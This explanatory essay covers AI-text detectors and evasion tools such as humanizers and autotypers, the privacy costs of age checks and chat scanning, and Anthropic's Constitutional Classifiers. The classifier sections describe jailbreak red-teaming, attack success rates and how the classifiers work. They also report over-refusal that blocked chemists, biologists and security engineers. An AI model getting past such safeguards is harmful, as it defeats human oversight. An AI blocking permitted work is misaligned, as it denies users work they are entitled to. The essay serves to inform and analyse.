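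These results are hard to reconcile with the near-total misses at Notre Dame unless performance depends heavily on the humanizer and the version of each product, as it seems to. Wang and colleagues used data from a public leaderboard for October 2026, in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of the 11 humanizers. On a scale where 1 means certainly human, Undetectable AI did worst, with an average of 0.13, while nine of the others scored 0.60 to 0.96. The texts, detectors and settings differed from those at Notre Dame, so this doesn't prove that detectors had caught up with Undetectable AI. But a university that chose its detector based on either result could be badly wrong within months.

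Rewording AI text to evade detection can even backfire. In the *Detecting the Machine* (2026) benchmark, a small language model reworded ChatGPT's answers from two collections. Light rewording never lowered a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. This is probably because the small model added patterns of its own.

Other approaches catch more humanized text but also flag more human writing. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options, to identify who had written each of a set of texts based on US federal agency prose. Jev separated human originals from humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.65 to 0.69 for four older detectors. The comparison did not include Pangram or GPTZero. With a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, Jev caught 57% of the humanized texts. In the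 university example, it would catch about 680 humanized essays instead of 48, but it would also flag 440 honest essays instead of 88. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Jev misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

AI companies could instead watermark text as their models generate it. The watermark steers a model towards words on a secret, changing list, and a detector checks whether the text contains more of them than expected. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used another model to paraphrase watermarked passages several times. The share of passages detected fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also tested a detector that searches a database of a model's past output, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing.

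### Can any detector win?

Sadasivan and colleagues also worked out a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between AI text and human text. For any set of texts, such as all the essays a detector would flag, an AI has one probability of producing a text in the set and a human has another. TV is the largest gap between those probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if AI and people write identically and 1 if no text could come from both.

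For the set of texts that a detector flags, the two probabilities are its sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so the first can exceed the second by at most TV, whatever the threshold. Taking all thresholds together gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Accusing students requires a stricter standard. Catching 90% of AI essays with a false-positive rate of 1% is possible only if the TV is at least 0.89.

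The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion holds only if TV shrinks as AI improves. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human web text than smaller ones. They had to collapse the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible, so this is weak evidence about modern chatbots. Karr's results suggest that TV is still large for text straight from a chatbot. Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that AI wrote from older articles and none of the originals, which implies a TV of about 0.97 for that sample.

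Chatbot text may be recognisable because of how companies train chatbots. Wang and colleagues cite work in which commercial detectors classified the output of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, as human writing. If assistant training creates the recognisable style, a more capable chatbot need not be harder to detect. Humanizers are designed to reduce TV, but their success against Pangram does not show that they have made it small, since a better detector might find a pattern that Pangram misses.

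Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can usually collect more evidence. Suppose that AI and human writing differ by a TV of δ in a single sample, such as a sentence. To reach an AUROC of ε from independent samples, the best detector needs a number n that grows as

n ∝ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the total variation distance between AI and human writing quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart, but some number is always enough unless the two are identical. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible AUROC from one sample is about 0.6, and it approaches 1 as samples accumulate. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing cut detection by about 15%, but longer texts still improved it.

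The two results are compatible, because the TV between human and AI text grows with the length of the text. They differ over how much text a detector will have. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases like a social media account with many posts. A teacher often has one essay, whose sentences share a topic and an author and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples.

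Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that a teacher usually doesn't know how each student writes. Both earlier analyses compare AI with a single known pattern of human writing, but some students write more like a chatbot than others. If a fraction π of students write within total variation distance (TV) δ of AI, the average false-positive rate must be at least π × (sensitivity − δ). For example, if 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, it flags at least 7.5% of honest essays, or 750 in 10,000.

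Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and they look too pessimistic for the best current detectors on AI text that hasn't been humanized. Isley and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less for Pangram on admissions essays. By Garland's formula, a detector with that rate and 80% sensitivity is possible only if at most about 0.13% of those writers write that close to AI text. The bound matters more for humanized text, which is designed to be closer to human writing. If even one student's writing is within 0.05 of humanized text, a school that wants a false-positive rate of 1% or less for every student can catch at most 6% of humanized essays.

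Garland proposes collecting more than a single text, such as drafts, earlier work or an oral defence. Many schools have done this by using writing logs.

### Writing logs

A writing log helps show how an essay was written, which is often impossible to tell from the finished text. Google Docs already keeps a version history, and Grammarly's Authorship, GPTZero's Writing Replay and Pangram's Writing Playback help teachers examine the writing process. *These teachers fight AI cheating* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Rachael Zeleny, writing director at the University of Baltimore, recommended a free app called Brisk after a surge of suspicious essays. Brisk shows instructors a video of the revisions and a count of edits, pastes and minutes spent.

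A falsely accused student can use a log to show hours of drafting, which is much better evidence than a second detector's score. But to have that evidence, students must write every assignment in software that logs their drafting. Someone who drafts on paper, dictates, or pastes in text from another program may leave a log that looks like cheating. Goldstein notes that a student who types a final draft in one sitting before a deadline may have no outline or notes to show, and advises against relying on the version history alone.

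Logs also take time. CELT warns that documenting their process can distract students from the assignment, and that extra checkpoints may demand too much of instructors. Brisk's video saves an instructor from grading a chatbot's work, but watching the video takes time too.

A log can also compromise a student's privacy by exposing false starts and abandoned opinions, and typing rhythm can help to identify the student. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a check that collects only keystroke timings, rounded to 5 milliseconds to limit what they reveal about the typist. Condrey, who works for a company called Writerslogic, reports an AUROC of 0.83 on data from 4,971 writers, which is far too low for the check to be the only evidence against anyone. More detailed logs would be harder to fake but would reveal more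 about the student, a tradeoff common to safeguards that need detailed records.

### Autotypers and autotyper detection

If 1,000 words appear in a document at 11:59 pm, a teacher can guess that the student pasted them. Autotypers remove this clue and add fake typos, deletions and revisions. One of these tools keeps working while the student is away. The Oman Observer report describes autotypers as a response to teachers who check version histories. Some companies combine an autotyper and a humanizer in one product, so one purchase can defeat both the AI detector and the version history check.

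Autotypers also make honest students' drafting logs less useful as a defence, because other students can buy convincing fakes.

GPTZero now sells autotyper detection, which looks at typing pace, bursts of typing and patterns of correction. *Which Autotyper Detection Software Is Best?*, a post by Thomas on the company's website, reports that GPTZero caught 97% of documents typed by seven popular autotypers, while its competitor Originality.ai caught 70%. GPTZero also claims a precision of 99.9%, meaning 999 of every 1,000 documents it flagged were autotyped.

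Precision depends on the base rate, and GPTZero's figures fit a test set in which about half the documents were autotyped. They imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%. If only 1% of a university's 10,000 documents were autotyped, the software would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so its precision would be about 91%. That would still be excellent, but the figures come from the seller, and autotyper companies can change their products in response.

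A student without an autotyper can also defeat a log by retyping a chatbot's essay by hand. Because a person is doing the typing, software that looks for mechanical typing has much less to detect. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to separate composing from copying. When people compose, a long pause is slightly more likely to follow another long pause. The correlation was 0.11 among 300 writers and about zero in a simulated replay. The signal is weak, though a long essay has thousands of pauses to average over. People who copy by hand may also not behave like the simulation. To protect privacy, the scheme would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a student prove that a log meets the test without revealing the log. According to the paper, explicit simulation could reproduce the signal, so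 a future autotyper might fake it too.

### Companies on both sides

Grammarly sells tools to both sides of this contest. Its Authorship tool helps professors screen for AI misconduct, while the same app lets students generate text, humanize it, and replace phrases that might set off a detector. In mid-2026 its parent company, Superhuman, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero and said that Grammarly's AI detector was one of its fastest-growing products. Tech Brew pointed out that Superhuman's own head of education, Jenny Maxwell, had called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". Undetectable AI also sells to both sides, offering a humanizer and a detector that it advertises as more than 99% accurate.

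AI detectors and humanizers increase demand for each other. When a detector flags more essays, more students turn to humanizers, and better humanizers give schools a reason to buy a newer detector. A company that sells both can profit whichever is ahead, so it has little financial reason to want the race to end.

This does not show that any company has weakened its detector to sell more rewriting. Schools would have good reason to drop a company caught doing so. Owning a humanizer could improve a detector by supplying fresh examples to train on, though the same knowledge could equally improve the humanizer. Companies that sell only detection also have a conflict of interest, because they gain from high accuracy claims and from fear of cheating. The claims about how well Pangram detects humanized text and how well GPTZero detects autotypers come from the companies themselves.

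Maxwell argues that most future writing will combine AI with human judgment, and estimates that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use. On that view, a rewriting tool is mainly a writing aid. George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, is more troubled by apps marketed as "help" than by those that openly advertise cheating, because students may not realise how much of the work the "help" apps will do.

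Even honest students pay for the contest between evasion and detection. A student who checks every essay before submitting it would spend $540 over a four-year degree, at $15 a month for nine months a year, on top of whatever the university pays for its own detector.

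## How safeguards that need evidence become surveillance

A writing log records every student's drafting so that a teacher can catch the few who cheat. Many other safeguards also collect data on everyone, because nobody knows in advance which users are dangerous, dishonest or too young. The operator stores some of this data, at least until someone has checked a flagged case or heard an appeal. Thieves can then steal it, police can ask for it, and staff can misread it and act against an innocent person.

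People who know about the collection may also change what they write or read. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, which were legal to read, fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, since it concerned government surveillance and what people read, not a company collecting their conversations.

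### Age checks

A website operator that wants to protect children has to estimate or verify the ages of adults too, because it doesn't know which users are children.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and some other content. This can happen even if the user gave an adult's date of birth when signing up.

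Adults whom the system mistakes for teens can accept the teen version or prove their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate but not the ID, and deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. So adults who don't want software analyzing their habits can stop it only by giving more sensitive data to another company, and some accounts don't have that option.

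How often this happens is unclear. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reported that YouTube's similar system had wrongly caught "countless" adults' accounts. Neither gave an error rate. OpenAI has promised regular safety reports from early 2027 but has not committed to including age-prediction error rates (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If 300 million adults used ChatGPT and the system mistook 1% of them for teens, three million people would have to choose between the teen version and an identity check. OpenAI could lower that number by requiring stronger signs that a user is young, but more children would then get the adult version.

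Adults misjudged to be minors also stand to lose more than they did at first. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give users it believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. An adult hunter mistaken for a teenager would face the same limits.

### The Discord leak

In 2025, hackers stole identity documents that users of Discord, a chat platform, had submitted for age checks. Users who thought Discord had misjudged their age could appeal by sending a photo of a government ID. Discord disclosed the breach on 3 October. Five days later it said that about 70,000 users "may have had government-ID photos exposed", SecurityWeek reported. The hackers also took names, email addresses, billing information and messages to support staff.

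Discord confirmed that about 70,000 users were affected, but the hackers claimed to have far more photos than that. Cyber Daily quoted the malware researcher vx-underground, who put the total at 2,185,151. Discord was counting people rather than photos, but that can't explain the gap, since it would mean about 31 photos per person. Discord had reason to understate the number to protect its reputation, and the hackers had reason to overstate it because they were trying to extort money. The larger figure remains unconfirmed.

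Discord and its contractor 5CA also disagree about who lost the documents. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord called the attack a breach of 5CA, but 5CA has denied that anyone hacked its systems.

The leak is a side effect of a fix. Age checks are sometimes wrong, so Discord let users appeal, and the appeals created a collection of ID photos worth stealing. The leak exposed people who had used the official way to correct an error, and unlike a stolen password, their faces and dates of birth can't be changed.

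Discord's newer system should send fewer people through an ID check. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, the platform infers most adults' ages from how long they have had an account, their devices and their activity. It asks for a face scan or an ID only when a user wants to leave the teen settings and it either can't tell their age or thinks they are a minor. This puts fewer documents at risk and spares some users a larger loss of privacy, but all users lose a little because the platform analyses everyone's behaviour.

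Governments are adding to the demand for age checks. Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June 2026, comes with a plan for a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Platforms could hardly enforce that minimum without checking adults' ages too.

### Scanning chats for threats

AI companies also look for users who may be planning violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how it does this. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write. When a tool flags a chat, trained staff read it in context and consider any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it may do so even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a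 weapon or a time. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal can't undo a report already made to the police.

Human review keeps many false positives from reaching the police, but it also means that strangers read innocent people's chats. Suppose a company scans a billion conversations and its software wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would then read 10,000 innocent conversations, some of them about the worst moments of people's lives. Because real attacks are rare, such false alarms are hard to avoid, as they were with burglar alarms.

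OpenAI had acknowledged in a 2025 post that its staff reviewed such chats and could contact the police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* linked the post to coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The pressure to report more people grew after a mass shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

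OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025. After human reviewers looked at the account, the company banned her but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of the company, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. It also relays OpenAI's argument for holding back, which is that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person.

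Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would report the same account if it found it today. OpenAI had made its reporting criteria more flexible, with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts. O'Leary dated that work to "several months ago", so the shooting was not the only cause. She also disclosed that the killer had got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

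Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later, but it would have given the police a chance to look into her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, and the company faces lawsuits for not alerting the police. According to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), Bill C-34 would make companies disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying the police. It would also require chatbot services to have emergency measures for crises.

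Neilson argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies will respond by being overly cautious, to their users' detriment. Neilson works for a group campaigning against the bill, but the incentives seem to favour over-reporting. A company that fails to report a user who goes on to kill someone faces lawsuits and extensive questioning, while someone who gets a needless visit from the police will usually keep quiet about it.

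### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, how many conversations it had scanned, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether most of the reports were justified.

Some reports look well founded. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article for the Korean outlet iNews24, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and planned to wait for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought, though police could not have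 known that from the chats.

A case in Brazil is harder to judge. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or had treated the exchange as fiction.

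Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports users too. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and that his target was the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that Anthropic told San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been charged. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic declined to show the police his messages, citing an internal policy. Withholding them protected some of his privacy but left officers to rely on the company's account of what he had meant.

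Deputies in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman after she told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that she faces a felony charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the case. Her messages said that she had just bought a gun, so Anthropic's reviewers were understandably alarmed. But someone could write the same thing in a paper diary in a rage and never act on it.

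None of these four cases is a proven false accusation, but they show how little a reviewer can learn from a chat about whether someone means what they write. They also show how much depends on decisions outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's published policy allows disclosure in an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death", but Brinsa found no public account of who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

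OpenAI has added some milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Losing an afternoon's work would harm a novelist flagged by mistake much less than a visit from armed officers.

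To look for patterns over time, the company has to keep more data. The American Prospect quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks concerning behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" so that it can catch escalation early. The Tumbler Ridge killer came back under a second account, which is a reason to track people this way. But it also means the company keeps files on people who have committed no crime, most of whom never will.

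Governments also request stored data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts from January to June 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other user data rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. The scanning did not necessarily cause this increase. ChatGPT stores chats partly so that users can return to them, and more police forces may have learned that they can ask for them. But governments can make the same requests for any record that a company keeps for safety.

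### Scanning private messages for abuse images

Online platforms have scanned for images of child sexual abuse for much longer than AI companies have scanned for threats. The most reliable method compares each file with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. Finding new images, or adults who are grooming children, requires software that interprets pictures or conversations, which leads to more mistakes.

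Kashmir Hill's 2022 New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* describes one of those mistakes. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police concluded that he had committed no crime, but only after obtaining his searches, messages, photos and location history from Google. Google still refused to restore the account, which had held more than a decade of emails and family photos.

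The European Union has spent four years arguing over how much message scanning to allow. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, applied even to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiators have provisionally dropped that part, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). An interim law adopted in July lets providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028.

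The dispute over permanent rules is largely about whose messages companies may scan. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between letting services scan all users voluntarily and requiring them to scan only suspects. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats. Negotiators also had not settled whether scanning could cover new images and grooming, or whether a judge should approve it. The next round is due on 8 December. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), a post by longtime opponent Patrick Breyer, reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

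Limiting scans to suspects would protect far more people than improving the software would, because most people's messages would never enter the system. But it would miss offenders whom nobody suspects yet, and finding them is the main argument for scanning everyone. Leaving out encrypted messages has a similar drawback, since offenders can move to encrypted apps.

### Ways to collect less

Engineers have proposed several ways to keep these safeguards while collecting less data. They work best for age checks, because a website only needs to know whether a user is old enough. They work less well for judging threats, because that requires private context.

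A person can prove to a website that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. A government or bank that already knows their date of birth puts a signed digital credential on their phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, like the one proposed for writing logs, that the credential belongs to someone over 18. Google published code for such proofs in July 2025. If Discord's appeals had worked this way, its contractor would have had no ID photos to lose. The cryptography is well understood, but it can't stop an adult from unlocking a phone for a child, and anonymous proofs make such sharing hard to detect. People without a suitable phone or ID would still need another way to prove their age, which could bring back the selfies and scanned passports.

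Processing data on the user's device keeps it off the company's servers. An app could estimate a person's age from a selfie and send the company only the result, although someone who controls the phone may be able to tamper with the app. The same approach is more controversial for private messages. In August 2021, Apple announced that before uploading photos to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple could have examined the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.

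Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that scanning on devices would give governments a tool they could extend to other content, such as political material. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The design would have kept Apple from seeing most innocent photos, but it would also have made people's phones search their owners' photos for someone else.

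Aggregated analysis lets a company study how people use a chatbot without staff reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A tool like this could show that many users are asking about a new kind of weapon. It cannot replace threat scanning, because a report to the police has to name a person and aggregation is designed to remove names.

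Deleting documents quickly limits how much a thief can take. A vendor that receives documents at a steady rate and deletes them after seven days holds about 2% of what it would hold under a one-year rule. Intruders who stay for months can still copy each week's documents as they arrive, and users have to trust that the vendor deletes them. Fortune reported that a few months after the leak, Discord ran a small test with Persona under the same seven-day limit.

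Quick deletion has larger drawbacks for threat scanning. A company that deletes chats after a week can't see a threat build up over two months. It may also destroy the only record that could clear someone. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer, for example, wants investigators to see more of his client's conversations with ChatGPT.

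## How safety classifiers block legitimate work

Besides scanning chats for threats after users write them, AI companies try to prevent their chatbots from giving dangerous help. They train their models to refuse requests for, say, a nerve agent, but people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past this training. Companies have therefore put safety classifiers around their models. These classifiers also block questions from chemistry students, biologists and security engineers, because such questions can look a lot like an attacker's.

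### How a classifier guards a model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic researchers added to Claude. One reads the user's prompt and can block it before Claude answers. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it. Both are language models that the researchers trained for this task.

The training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. In a version for chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with making or acquiring certain toxic agents and allow questions about medicines, fireworks and school chemistry. They also allow questions about making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to stop only chemical weapons. A language model without safety training then writes example prompts and answers for each rule. The researchers translate and paraphrase these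 examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers to tell allowed examples from blocked ones.

The list of allowed subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones. Adding examples of permitted subjects improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. Early experiments also suggested that the team could reduce false positives by expanding the allowed list to include subjects the previous version had wrongly blocked.

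The second classifier can't wait for the full answer, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. One estimate above the threshold stops the answer for good, so what counts is the highest estimate so far:

score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

A long harmless answer therefore has more chances to trigger a false positive than a short one. The classifier can also stop a harmful answer too late. In 1.17% of about 10,000 simulated attacks, the answer already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped it.

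### The first system

Anthropic made its prototype very strict and invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one in more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use. An improved version that covered the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74%.

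The best-known results come from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In a week-long public demo in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

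An average over all conversations understates the effect on chemists, because most conversations aren't about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues looked at 1,000 chemistry conversations and found that Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a PhD-level test.

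Bigger classifiers cost more to run but made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones had too little knowledge of chemistry. The team also deliberately accepted some over-refusal. It set its thresholds partly with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and allowed up to 5 percentage points of extra refusals on it.

### A cheaper successor

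In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system harder to break and cheaper to run. They first had one classifier read each answer together with its question, since some answers look harmful only in context. This roughly halved the rate of serious breaches but made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run. Their next two changes dealt with the added expense.

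One was to use two classifiers in sequence. A cheap one checks everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one, which makes the final decision. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers, and f is the share of traffic that the first passes to the second. In the team's version, the cheap classifier cost a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. A false positive from the cheap classifier wastes some computing but does not block anybody, so its threshold can be low.

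The team's other change was to replace the first classifier with a linear probe. To generate text, Claude computes long lists of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Claude has already computed the activations, so c₁ is close to zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced average compute to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been. The team also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens to make a single odd word less likely to trigger it.

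In December 2025, Anthropic ran the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in "shadow" mode, scoring real conversations without blocking them. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

### Comparing the generations

Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the first system and measured it alongside the new one. In the table, an attack counts as a serious breach if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

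| | First system, 2025 results | First system, rebuilt for comparison | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects blocked | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Successful attacks | 4.4% of automated attacks, against 86% without classifiers | 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per 1,000 | 1 serious breach in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per 1,000 |
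| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.073% of queries | 0.050% of queries |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of running Claude | 100 (the baseline) | 3.5, or about 1% on top of running Claude |

In the like-for-like comparison in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third. The paper describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample, a different model and a narrower set of forbidden subjects. A version with two classifiers and no probe had a refusal rate of only 0.036%, so the last round of efficiency improvements may have added some refusals.

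The evidence on computing is much stronger. The new system uses about a thirtieth as much as the old one, although some of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering rather than the design.

Security probably improved too, but one breach is weak evidence. If the new system were as easy to break as the old one, testers would still find one breach or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The two intermediate designs also had about half the old breach rate, which makes luck a less likely explanation. However, the bounties, some of the questions and the version of Claude changed between rounds.

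Anthropic ran both studies and benefits from good results because it sells Claude. Only Anthropic employees wrote the second paper, while the first had a few outside authors. Most of the attackers were outsiders, and bounties of up to $35,000 in the later rounds gave them good reason to try hard. Outsiders cannot check the refusal rates, because only Anthropic has the traffic. The rates also include every refused query, harmless or not.

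The comparison has no separate figures for chemists or biologists, whom the first system affected most. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A system could therefore improve results for the average user without improving them for a toxicologist.

Even with these gaps, the classifiers are a good example of a safeguard whose side effects shrank as its makers revised it. Refusals fell from 44% of traffic to well under 1%, and the extra computing fell from about 24% to 1%. During those revisions, the range of forbidden subjects stayed much the same or narrowed, but in 2026 Anthropic made it much broader.

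### Blocked biologists and security engineers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give someone making a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. The company's classifier could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough, and waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

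When Claude Fable 5's safety classifier flagged a question, an older and less capable model answered it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to the older model by about 85%. Anthropic did not say how many of the remaining fallbacks would involve harmless questions, or how many dangerous questions the new classifier misses.

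Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The classifier is correctly applying a rule that covers legitimate research. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher can have the same question as a weapon maker. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help that researcher.

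Safety classifiers also block legitimate security engineers, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". The company was still trying to reduce false positives for people who just want to write secure code. Attackers can also deliberately trigger false positives to deny legitimate users a service.

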